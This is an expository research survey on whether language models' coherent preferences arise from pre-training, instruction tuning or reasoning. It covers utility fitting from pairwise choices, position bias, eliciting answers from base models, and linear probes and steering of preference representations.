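# Where coherent preferences in language models come from: pre-training, instruction tuning or reasoning

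## What a coherent preference is and which training stage could produce it

Large language models usually answer when asked which of two things they prefer. A typical question describes two outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "You receive a horse", and allows only A or B as a reply. Both come from a list of 500 outcomes that *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) put to 23 models. The list also includes "You receive $10". Suppose a model picks the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the $10, and the horse over the $10. These answers fit a ranking. If it instead picks the $10 over the horse, the answers form a cycle, and no ranking of the three items fits them.

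Language models' preferences can form cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which of two people a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman over the athlete.

Models' answers contain far fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, than random answers would. Comparing three items in pairs allows eight patterns of answers, six of which are rankings, so random answers form a cycle a quarter of the time. Ten items make 45 pairs, and only about one pattern in ten million is a ranking. When a model's answers about hundreds of items mostly fit one ranking, something in how the model was made has to explain it. The candidates are pre-training on text, the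 instruction tuning that turns the model into an assistant, and the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

The dispute began in 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues reported that models' choices fit a utility function, and that the fit was closer in larger models. They took this as a sign that value systems had emerged. This contradicted the common view, as the Center for AI Safety's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* describes it, that models are capable but passive tools. Researchers using stricter tests have since found much less coherence.

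### From single choices to a utility

A pairwise preference is the option a model picks when it has to choose between two, or the probability that it picks that option. A model can answer the same question differently when the question is repeated or the options are swapped, so testers ask several times in both orders and record how often it picks each option. If the model picks a horse over a kayak in 14 of 20 trials, it prefers the horse with probability 0.7. Any probability above one half counts as a preference.

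An ordering ranks items from least to most preferred, without distances between them. Pairwise preferences produce an ordering if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two items, the model either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if the model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. When both conditions hold on a finite list, a utility function U can assign each item a number so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the model prefers x to y. For example, if the model prefers a horse to a kayak and a kayak to $10, their utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 900, 2 and −5. Any numbers that keep the order are equally valid, so utility in this sense carries no more information than the ordering.

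Estimating the distances between items' scores takes extra data, such as how often each item wins. Suppose the horse beats the kayak in 70% of trials and the kayak beats the $10 in 95%. In a random utility model, each item has a score plus random noise, and the item with the higher total wins. If the noise had the same distribution for every item, the gap in scores would be wider between the kayak and the $10 than between the horse and the kayak.

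Coherence is the degree to which a model's pairwise preferences fit together, and a claim about coherence needs to specify how it is measured. One measure is whether the model's preferences over a fixed list of options are free of cycles. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) use another in *Incoherent Values?*. They take an option A that the model prefers to B, write an improved version A+ with more of whatever makes A attractive, and check whether the model also prefers A+ to B. A model with no cycles on the original list can still fail this second test.

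### Why a ranking needs no desire behind it

Chawla and colleagues also asked models which of two US cities has the larger population, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Accurate answers form a ranking, but the ranking doesn't show that the model prefers long half-lives.

A consistent ranking requires only that the probability of answering "A" or "B" track a single quantity belonging to the items. For cities, the quantity is population. For a kayak and a horse, it could be the resale price, how warmly people write about each, or the model's estimate of what most people would choose. Any of these would give transitive answers. Chawla and colleagues therefore use "preference" to mean only that a model behaves as if an ordering generated its choices, and they make no claim about the mechanism. This section uses the same definition. We can still ask where such a preference comes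 from, because something in training or in the answering process had to make the answers track one quantity instead of several.

### The stages of training and what each one rewards

In pre-training, the model reads a large amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to give the actual next token a higher probability. If one forum user prefers horses and another prefers kayaks, the model does best by predicting what each of them writes, and the training objective doesn't reward it for making their preferences agree.

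The result is a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, stresses that such a model treats an instruction as text to complete. Given the kayak question, it may well continue it with an option C instead of answering.

Many developers now add a mid-training stage, so many base models are not the product of pre-training alone. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training, typically on more specialised data such as code, mathematics and instruction-style text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on 100 billion more, which deliberately included instruction data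 and written-out reasoning. The Olmo 3 base model comes after mid-training, so it has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model, and it usually starts with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions with example answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to predict the answers. As *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) explains, this is still next-token prediction, but on different data. The model is rewarded for imitating the example answers.

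The next stage is preference optimisation. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A separate reward model learned to predict which answers human labellers preferred. The language model then generated answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updated its weights according to the reward model's scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In both methods, the preferences are the labellers' preferences among answers. A labeller can prefer a polite, accurate answer without ranking the things it describes, such as horses and kayaks.

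Some models then go through reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains them to write a chain of reasoning before the final answer. For Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of that family, much of the reward came from checking whether its solutions to mathematics and coding problems were right. The kayak question has no right answer to check, so any effect on it must come from training on other problems.

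Users can often turn off a model's written reasoning, but doing so leaves its weights unchanged, including the effects of reinforcement learning. Comparing the model's answers with reasoning on and off therefore tests how writing out the reasoning affects them, but doesn't show how reasoning training changed the model.

Post-training used to be a very small part of training. According to *Large Language Models*, pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, while the largest InstructGPT models needed 4.9 for instruction tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. Post-training's share has since grown. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took roughly 47 days for all the base stages and nine for post-training, though the nine include repeated runs to find good settings. These ratios don't settle which stage coherence comes from, because a short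 stage can reorganise what a long one supplied.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

On the **pre-training hypothesis**, the model learns a preference ordering from text and the later stages only expose it. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble each other more, and they suggest overlapping pre-training data as the cause, which is consistent with this hypothesis. The more general superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gets its abilities from pre-training and that post-training makes them easy to reach. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures "easy to reach" by the length of the shortest program that brings a model up to strong performance on a task. That program could take megabytes or even gigabytes at pre-training checkpoints, but less than a kilobyte after post-training. The tasks were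 mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, so the result supports the hypothesis about preferences only by analogy. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) provides evidence against the general hypothesis, because base models that received only the superficial part of alignment still trailed the fully aligned models, particularly on mathematics and truthfulness.

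The **post-training hypothesis** holds that the base model has no single preference ordering and that tuning creates one. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) assume something similar when they hypothesize that certain kinds of later fine-tuning do damage by interfering with the post-training "that gave the model its coherence". *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that instruction tuning sets the stances a model takes and that widely used preference datasets then mostly reinforce them. This gives the hypothesis some support, but it concerns which values a model expresses, not how well they fit together. An intermediate position is that the ordering forms in pre-training and post-training makes it dominant. This would follow if, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model*, pre-training teaches a model many characters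 and post-training elicits and refines one of them.

According to the **reasoning hypothesis**, a model forms coherent preferences while answering, rather than storing a ranking of options in its weights. When it writes out its considerations first, it tends to arrive at similar ones each time, which makes its answers consistent with one another.

| Hypothesis | Base model | Tuned model, reasoning off | Same model, reasoning on |
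|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Already coherent, if the test can read its choices | Coherent, with much the same ordering as the base model | Little change |
| Post-training | Little coherence, even with a test suited to base models | Coherent | Little change |
| Reasoning | Little coherence | Little coherence | Coherent |

Ajayi and colleagues add a prediction to the last row. They argue that if reasoning constructs coherence, it should improve coherence most where the model was least coherent without it. This prediction should be treated with some care, because a model that already scores near the top has little room to improve under any hypothesis.

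The pre-training and post-training hypotheses differ only in the table's first column, which covers the base model, and the base model is the hardest one to test. A low score there can mean that the model has no ordering, or only that it did not treat the question as a question. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) ran into this problem when it used base models to judge texts. One base model with eight billion parameters gave only the scores 0 and 10. The paper concludes that, at the sizes it tested, the gap between a base model and its tuned sibling mixes "the creation of a judge" with any knowledge that tuning added, and that comparing the two models cannot separate these effects. A high score from a base model would tell us more, provided its mid-training data had not already taught it to act like an assistant.

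### Content, consistency and decisiveness

Each hypothesis could also be right about some aspects of coherent preferences and wrong about others, because the term covers three properties that can have different origins. Content is which items rank above which others. Consistency is how well the pairwise preferences fit together. Decisiveness is how far the choice probabilities lie from one half. A common measure of decisiveness averages |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the probability of choosing one item over the other. It ranges from 0 for a model that picks each item in a pair equally often to 1 for a model that always makes the same choice on a given pair.

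A model that prefers a horse to a kayak, a kayak to $10 and a horse to $10, each with probability 0.55, is perfectly consistent, but its decisiveness is only 0.1. A model that prefers a horse to a kayak, a kayak to $10 and $10 to a horse, each with probability 0.99, has a decisiveness of 0.98 but no ordering at all. Mazeika and colleagues likewise caution that the growing decisiveness in their data does not by itself show whether the preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements". Low decisiveness doesn't always mean that a model's answers are uncertain, either. A model that always picks option A, whatever it says, answers with complete firmness, but its decisiveness is zero because every item wins half the time once testers average over both orders.

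Content and consistency can come apart in training. Chawla and colleagues point out that pre-training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values. Imagine just three groups of equal size. One ranks horse over kayak over $10, another kayak over $10 over horse, and the last $10 over horse over kayak. A model that imitates a random author each time will choose the horse over the kayak with probability two thirds, the kayak over the $10 with probability two thirds, and the $10 over the horse with probability two thirds. Every author is consistent and the mixture is a cycle. If tuning then makes the model imitate the first group only, the cycle disappears, although the surviving ordering came entirely from pre-training. (Tuning need not have this effect. Chawla and colleagues note that it, too, pools the judgements of many annotators.)

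Decisiveness causes a more practical problem because it affects measures of consistency. If a model follows one fixed ordering with probability 0.6 on every pair, single answers to the three questions that compare three options will form a cycle 24% of the time. If the probability rises to 0.95 and the ordering stays the same, the rate drops to just under 5%. A training stage that only made the model more decisive would therefore seem, from a count of cycles, to have created most of the coherence.

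## Getting preferences out of a base model

A base model asked to choose between two gambles may choose each of them in turn. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten of Meta's Llama models, five base and five tuned, on pairs of gambles. Its appendix reprints an answer from the base model Llama 3 8B, which had to choose between a 9 in 24 chance of $22.89 and a 10 in 24 chance of $19.32. The model first chooses Gamble 1, then Gamble 2, then neither. It goes on to produce lines about not knowing what to choose, being unable to choose and refusing to choose. It then chooses Gamble 1 because of its prize and odds, chooses Gamble 2 for a similar reason, and has started on Gamble 1 again when the answer breaks off.

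This is a useless answer but a reasonable continuation, since plenty of texts, such as phrasebooks and grammar exercises, follow a question with several possible replies. Repetition also makes further repetition more likely. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models' reasoning, describe a circuit called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Once a few lines have begun with "I choose", another line like them becomes likely. None of this shows how the model would rank the two gambles, or whether it would rank them at all.

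It can be unclear whether a base model's output is an answer, a problem Chan and colleagues call the instruction-following confound. For example, textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose, so a base model may complete "Answer:" with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. They also gave 13 base models prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where "Sam made dinner" follows. In a second version, the middle sentence was "Sam made dinner", from which "Ann had lunch" does not follow. Most of the models completed both versions with the half of the first sentence that the prompt had not yet repeated, so the valid conclusions seem to have been by-products of a pattern in the wording.

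Their argument is about reasoning, where answers are right or wrong. A coherence test measures only whether the answers are consistent with each other, and a base model can pass it by following a simple rule. The five gambles in each of Song and colleagues' sets all have different prizes, so a model that always chose the gamble with the larger prize would rank them with perfect consistency.

Questions with known answers can test whether a base model can answer in the format being used. If it completes "The population of Madrid is" correctly but can't say which of two cities is larger in the A-or-B format, the problem is the format, and the model's inconsistent answers about horses and kayaks are no evidence that it lacks preferences. Gambles allow a similar check when one option is clearly better than another. One of Song and colleagues' sets, as printed, includes a 10 in 24 chance of 4.75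 and a 10 in 24 chance of 4.24. A model that often chooses the second isn't responding to the numbers.

### Forcing a single token

Song and colleagues prevented the rambling by ending each prompt with "I choose Gamble" and letting the model add only one token. For the tuned models, they put the same words at the start of the model's reply. Every trial then produced a usable choice, and base and tuned models faced nearly the same task. The method also takes little compute, which matters when an experiment has 60,000 trials.

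Cutting off the output after the first choice hides the problem without solving it. A tester who did this with the Llama transcript would have recorded a preference for Gamble 1 and missed that the model went on to choose Gamble 2 and then neither. Chan and colleagues object to the practice because the "C" that a program extracts may be the start of a sentence about why C is wrong. A sensible precaution is to let the model continue in a sample of trials and read what it writes.

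Song and colleagues acknowledge that a single token also leaves no room for written reasoning. The method is therefore suitable for comparing base models with tuned models that have reasoning off, but not for studying reasoning itself. They also presented every pair in six formats, with odds as fractions or percentages and prizes with or without a dollar sign, and found that such small changes could produce very different output.

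### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to pick the option in a given place or with a given label, regardless of its content. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) measured it by asking five models to compare the answer options of quiz questions two at a time, in both orders. The models picked the same option both times for 67% to 83% of pairs. A model that ignored position would do so every time, and random answers would do so about half the time. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, had the lowest score, reversing its answer on about a third of pairs when the options swapped places. These results come from 2024 models answering questions with right answers, so they don't show how current models handle questions of value.

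Position bias can make a model look perfectly coherent or completely indifferent, depending on how the tester asks. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and a tester offers it pairs from the list horse, kayak, $10, always naming the earlier item first. The model picks the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the $10 and the horse over the $10. These answers form a perfectly consistent ranking, but it comes from the order of the tester's list.

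Suppose the tester asks about each pair ten times in each order. The horse wins all ten trials that list it first and none of the ten that list it second, so its win rate is exactly 0.5. The same is true of every item in every pair. A fitted utility model would give all the items the same score, as it would for a language model with no preference between any two of them.

Song and colleagues combined both option orders and ten random seeds into counts out of 20, so a count of 10 could come from an indifferent model or from one that always picks the first option. The always-first model would also pass both of their transitivity tests, since win rates of 0.5 for every pair contain no cycle. Reporting the two orders separately before averaging them would distinguish these cases, because an indifferent model picks the first option about half the time, while a biased one picks it far more or far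 less often.

Real models usually fall between these extremes, with both a preference and a bias. Averaging over the orders then keeps the direction of the preference but shrinks it. The amount of shrinkage is easier to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 when p is one half and grows without limit as p nears 1. Suppose that a model's preference for the horse over the kayak adds 1 to the horse's log-odds, and that being listed first adds 3 to either item's log-odds. The horse's log-odds are then 1 + 3 = 4 when it is listed first and 1 − 3 = −2 when the kayak is listed first.

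| Measure for the horse | Horse listed first | Kayak listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Log-odds | 4 | −2 | 1 (a probability of 0.73) |

A tester who records only the most probable answer sees a tie. Averaging the probabilities across both orders shows a faint preference, while averaging the log-odds recovers the 0.73 that the model would show without the bias. This last method requires the model's probabilities and works only if the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds whichever item comes first, which the tester has to check.

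### Sampled choices and answer-token probabilities

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token, and a separate rule then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how the rule picks. At temperature 1, it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and at temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one.

Repeating a question ten times at temperature 0 therefore gives the same answer ten times, apart from occasional flips when two tokens are almost tied and rounding changes which one is chosen. The ten answers contain about as much information as one. With both orders included, an item's win rate against another is almost always near 0, 0.5 or 1. A preference of 51% looks the same as one of 99%, provided that it survives the swap. This makes the model look more decisive than it is when its preference outweighs the effect of position, and indifferent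 when position has the stronger effect. A utility model fitted to such data has almost no information for estimating the distances between items.

Sampling at a higher temperature does produce intermediate rates, but estimating them precisely takes many draws. If the true probability is 0.7 in both orders, 20 draws give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.10, so results from 0.5 to 0.9 would be unsurprising. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 2,100 draws per pair. The draws also have to be independent. Song and colleagues reset the random seed before each trial, and their appendix lists one of the ten seeds twice. If the list is accurate, one draw in ten repeated another.

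The tester can also read the answer-token probabilities directly, which are the limits that the sampled frequencies approach as the number of draws grows. The tester runs the model once with the options in each order, stops where the answer would begin, and reads the probabilities of the two answer tokens. If "A" has a probability of 0.56 and "B" 0.24, the model prefers A with probability 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24) = 0.7. This measure is continuous and has no sampling error.

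The division can also mislead when the two tokens have a low total probability. A base model might give "A" a probability of 0.03 and "B" 0.01, with the other 0.96 going to a blank line, a third option or the start of a sentence. The ratio still comes to 0.75, but it covers only 4% of what the model would write. A tester should report the total probability of the two tokens beside the ratio, and treat pairs with a low total as missing data. Ending the prompt with words such as "I choose Gamble" should raise the total considerably. This change doesn't answer Chan and colleagues' objection, because a high probability for "C" may still include texts that go on to reject C. Token probabilities are also of little use with reasoning on, since the text before the token already determines the answer.

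### Showing the model what an answer looks like

Worked examples can make a base model more likely to answer. If the real question follows several solved ones that each end in a letter, the natural way to continue the text is with another letter. Zhao and colleagues put five such examples before every question. The examples don't change the model's weights, so whatever they bring out was available in the base model.

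However, the examples can also influence the model's answers. Chan and colleagues warn that a model may learn only their surface features, such as the answer format or how often each label occurs. If four of five examples have the answer A, the model could favour A on the sixth question, so it is better to use an even number of examples and give half of them the answer B. Examples that express preferences would give the model part of the preference ordering being tested. Factual comparisons, such as which of two cities is larger, avoid this.

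Example answers alone can be enough to get a base model to follow instructions. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, took an existing prompt of four instructions with answers and deleted the instructions. Two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, saw only the four answers, one of them a refusal, before each new instruction. According to GPT-4's ratings on 1,000 test instructions, the models responded about as well as with the full prompt and much better than with a bare question-and-answer template.

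This success complicates a test of preferences. Four polite, helpful answers set a format and also make a polite, helpful assistant the likely author of the next answer, so the choices that follow may reflect that character's preferences. A base model has no default character, so every prompt influences which character answers. A tester can at least repeat the test with different sets of examples, including some that are nothing like an assistant's answers. If the order of preferences changes with the examples, the examples account for part of it.

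In their main experiment, An and colleagues went further and changed the model's weights. Their method, response tuning, is instruction tuning without the instructions. Each training text contains only a marker that opens the assistant's turn and a response, so the model learns what responses look like but not how they relate to instructions. If the model answers sensibly when given instructions at test time, it must have learned to connect instructions with responses during pre-training.

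They applied this to four base models with between two and nine billion parameters, using responses from three standard datasets. Averaged over the datasets, human raters accepted 84% of the answers from the response-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 90% of those from Gemma 2 9B, whereas untuned base models rarely gave a valid response. When GPT-4 compared the answers with those of fully instruction-tuned versions, the response-tuned models won about 38% and 40% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The response-tuned models were worse at following detailed requirements. For example, when asked to put keywords after each question and separate them with semicolons, one model put them before the questions and used commas.

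A base model that rambles may understand the question well enough and lack only a settled habit of replying. This is another reason not to read a poor result as a lack of preferences. Researchers could test for preferences by tuning the base model lightly on responses alone, then asking it for its choices.

Tuning on responses alone has two drawbacks. The first is that the model being tested is no longer quite the base model. When An and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on responses from Alpaca, one of the three datasets, its score fell from 63 to 57 on the knowledge test MMLU and from 56 to 44 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The second and larger drawback is that responses express values, which the model can pick up. In another experiment, they mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into sets of 1,000 responses. Models tuned on these sets refused unsafe requests far more often, although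 the tuning data contained no unsafe requests. With enough refusals in the data, they refused almost as often as models trained on requests and refusals together.

A preference ordering measured after such tuning could come partly from the tuning data. Tuning on responses that express no values, such as single letters split evenly between A and B, would reduce this risk. But An and colleagues' main results come from full written answers, so it's unclear whether single letters would teach the model to reply.

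### Reading an ordering from activations

Researchers can use a linear probe to look for preferences without having the model answer questions. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, for every token. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a weighted sum of these numbers. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research post on the forum LessWrong, applied this method to both the tuned and the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google.

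The project began by showing the tuned model two tasks at a time, telling it to choose one and complete it, and recording which one it started. The 10,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. A Thurstone model used the choices to estimate a utility μ for each task, where the probability of choosing task A over task B is Φ(μ_A − μ_B) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparing every pair would have taken about 50 million questions, so an algorithm picked pairs with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far, using about 15 comparisons per task. Three repeat runs gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals. The model preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests.

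The probe then had to predict these utilities from activations. For each task the researcher gave the model that task alone, with no second option, and recorded the activations x at layer 31 of 62. Ridge regression finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σ(μ_i − w·x_i − b)² + α‖w‖²

The first term is the prediction error over all tasks. The second penalises large weights to discourage the probe from fitting noise, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher chose α using 2,000 new tasks and tested the probe on 2,000 more, with utilities from a fresh round of choices.

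On the tuned model, the predicted and measured utilities correlated at 0.86. The probe also correctly predicted which task the model would choose in 77% of pairs. The maximum for any set of utilities was about 87%, because utilities couldn't fit all of the model's choices. A probe could score this well just by recognising topics, for example by detecting mathematics if the model likes mathematics. The researcher therefore trained probes on 11 of the 12 topics and tested them on the one left out. The correlation for the tuned model fell only to 0.82. For the base model it was 0.63, a much larger drop from its score on familiar topics. A small text-embedding model, which summarises a text's content as a list of numbers, reached 0.35. The tuned model's probe outperformed the base model's most on harmful and sensitive requests, mathematics and coding, which are subjects that post-training concentrates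 on.

These numbers fit the intermediate hypothesis, that much of the ordering is present after pre-training and post-training sharpens it, but the comments under the post weaken that reading. One commenter pointed out that the embedding model had only 22 million parameters, which made it a weak baseline for a 27-billion-parameter model. The researcher then tried Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which did almost as well as the base model's probe, with a similar pattern across topics. So the base model's activations contained little information about the preferences beyond what a good summary of the task's content would contain.

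Another objection concerned the token at which the probe read the activations. For the tuned model, this was a marker that opens the model's turn in a chat. A commenter asked whether it was fair to read a base model at a turn marker that had never appeared in its training. The researcher replied that the base model's probe had used the last token of the task text instead. The comparison is still unfair, because a tuned model can learn to gather information about the whole request at the turn marker, whereas the last token of a task may be a full stop. The researcher conceded that post-training might simply teach the model to do this. The gap between 0.82 and 0.63 would then mostly reflect where the probe read the activations, rather than the preferences. The researcher planned to try averaging the activations over the whole prompt, though this would not rule out the simpler explanation either.

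The project has since become a paper, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), which used 6,000 tasks, randomised the order of the options and added a second model, Qwen 3.5 122B. On held-out topics, the probes reached 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen, and both beat the larger embedding model. This supports the claim that tuned models represent more than the content of a task. The paper's main experiments concern tuned models, and no independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with a base model, so the evidence for the base-model result still comes from the post and the exchange beneath it.

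### Why a readable ordering need not be the base model's own

The base model made no choices in this experiment. Its probe learned only from the tuned model's utilities, so the correlation of 0.63 measures how well the base model's activations predict the tuned model's choices. It does not show whether the base model would choose consistently, because it would be just as high if the base model had no preference ordering.

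If the sign of every utility is reversed, so that the most liked task becomes the least liked, ridge regression returns the weights −w and the constant −b, with the same error and correlation as before. The base model's activations therefore contain features from which a probe can build the tuned model's ordering or its exact opposite equally well, depending on the labels used to train it.

Probes can learn people's preferences in the same way. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that pre-trained models already encode preference information, and uses probes to extend a small set of labels to more data for fine-tuning. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to pick which of two replies a person had liked better. A linear probe was right on about 61% of new pairs. The first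 version of the paper had reported 84.5%, so a single high probe score should be treated with care. Neither result shows that the model shares the preferences the probe recovers.

The LessWrong post offers two explanations of why the base model's probe works. The first is that pre-training teaches a model to represent what the character it is currently writing would value, and the model uses the same mechanism for every character, including the assistant that post-training makes its default. The second is that the base model has only descriptive features that correlate with being liked, much as a "leads to food" feature would correlate with what an animal wants, and that post-training may later connect these features to choice.

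Gilg and colleagues found some evidence that different personas in a tuned model share a representation of preferences. A probe trained on the default assistant predicted the choices of a prompted evil character with a correlation of 0.24, although the two characters' utilities correlated at −0.15. The team called the representation "largely shared across personas" in an earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, but in the current version they claim only that some preference information transfers. When they trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of prompting it, transfer between that character and the assistant almost disappeared, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. Training can therefore produce preferences that an existing probe doesn't detect, so it is risky to assume that base and tuned models share a representation just because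 a separate probe works on each.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations and observing the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. In Gemma, varying the strength of this change moved the probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.01 to about 0.99, while a random direction had no effect. The post had reported a shift of only about 17 percentage points, but its pairs included some where the model may have chosen whichever task came first. The same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen. At least in Gemma, then, the direction can change the tuned model's choices as well as predict them. Showing the same for a base model would require changing its activations and observing its own choices, which is possible only if the base model answers the question.

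## Measuring coherence from pairwise choices

Once a model gives usable answers, the tester has a win rate for each pair of options and has to work out how consistent the win rates are with one another. Researchers use several measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another, largely because the measures treat weak preferences differently.

### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* include gifts such as the kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% decline in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. The prompt describes two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of these (7%) to fit each model's utilities. For each pair, they took ten answers in each order, usually at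 temperature 1, or about 179,000 answers per model.

As in the experiment on Gemma's task choices, an algorithm prioritised pairs with similar utilities and few comparisons so far, because testers learn very little from a choice between outcomes with very different utilities, such as a kayak and an asteroid strike. The algorithm started with random pairs in which each outcome appeared twice, then added pairs in batches of 500 and refitted the utilities after each batch.

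The utilities again come from a Thurstone model, but each outcome x now has its own variance σ²(x) as well as a mean utility μ(x), so

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where x ≻ y means that the model chooses x over y, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the horse has a mean of 1, the kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 1. The model then chooses the horse with probability Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. If the horse's variance were 9 instead, the probability would drop to 0.62. With a mean and a variance for every outcome, the fit has 1,000 numbers to estimate.

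The team checked the fit on random pairs that were not used in the fitting. Accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the utilities predict the option that the model chose more often. Average confidence is the mean of max(P, 1 − P), which is decisiveness on another scale (a confidence of 90% equals a decisiveness of 0.8). To measure cycles, the team drew random triples and estimated how often the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

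GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 92.0% and a confidence of 90.3%. A simulated chooser that answered at random had an accuracy of 50.3% and a confidence of 58.7%. Mazeika and colleagues report the cycle rates only as logarithms, −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for the random chooser, and don't name the base. In base ten, the rates would be 2.5% and 33%. The 33% is higher than expected, because random answers should form a cycle only a quarter of the time, but the treatment of ties may explain the difference.

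The coin-flipper's true confidence is 50%, but 20 flips seldom split evenly, and the more frequent answer gets 58.8% of them on average. Sampling error therefore accounts for the gap between 50% and the reported 58.7%. Any decisiveness computed from 20 answers has this upward bias, which is largest for models with weak preferences.

### The rise with scale

Accuracy and confidence rose with a model's score on the knowledge test MMLU, and the cycle rate fell below 1% in the highest-scoring models. The correlation between MMLU score and accuracy was 0.76. MMLU score is the measure of scale here, rather than the number of parameters, which the developers of several of the models have never published.

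A related test used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. If a model values a lottery L at its expected utility, then U(L) = Σ pᵢU(oᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome oᵢ. The average error in this equation also fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. This is a stricter test than transitivity because it depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order. (A model with the same utility for everything would satisfy the equation trivially.)

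Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict the utilities from a model's activations. The probe's accuracy was near chance for a Llama model with one billion parameters and approached that of the fitted utilities for one with 70 billion. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated highly across seven languages, different wordings and different option labels.

None of this evidence involves a base checkpoint. The appendix lists 33 models, ten more than the main text mentions, and describes them as chat models. Every open-weight model on the list has "Chat", "Instruct" or "it" (for "instruction-tuned") in its name, and the other five are commercial assistants such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later NeurIPS 2025 version has the same list. Because the paper that began the dispute compares only tuned models, its trend could reflect better pre-training, better post-training or both.

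Decisiveness also complicates the trend, because it affects these measures even when testers take the majority of 20 answers. If a model follows one ordering with probability 0.6 on every pair, the higher-ranked item wins a majority with probability 0.76 and ties with probability 0.12. That ordering would then predict only about 81% of the majorities, counting each tie as half right, and about 15% of triples would form cycles if a coin decided the ties. At a probability of 0.95, the ordering would predict practically all the majorities and the cycles would disappear.

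Larger models were more decisive, which alone would account for some of their higher accuracy and lower cycle rate, though it is unclear how much. A tester could measure this by simulating answers from each model's fitted utilities, with the same pairs and number of trials, and then refitting the utilities to the simulated answers. If the real answers gave an accuracy of 81% and the simulated ones 82%, weak preferences would explain nearly all of the shortfall from 100%. If the simulated answers gave 95% instead, the model's preferences would really conflict with the fitted ordering.

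### When the model answers A both times

If a model always answers A, averaging over both orders gives both options in every pair a win rate of 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is the right result because always answering A is a learned way to express indifference when the prompt allows only A or B. For example, GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both. They also found that averaging over the orders improved held-out accuracy in a wide range of models.

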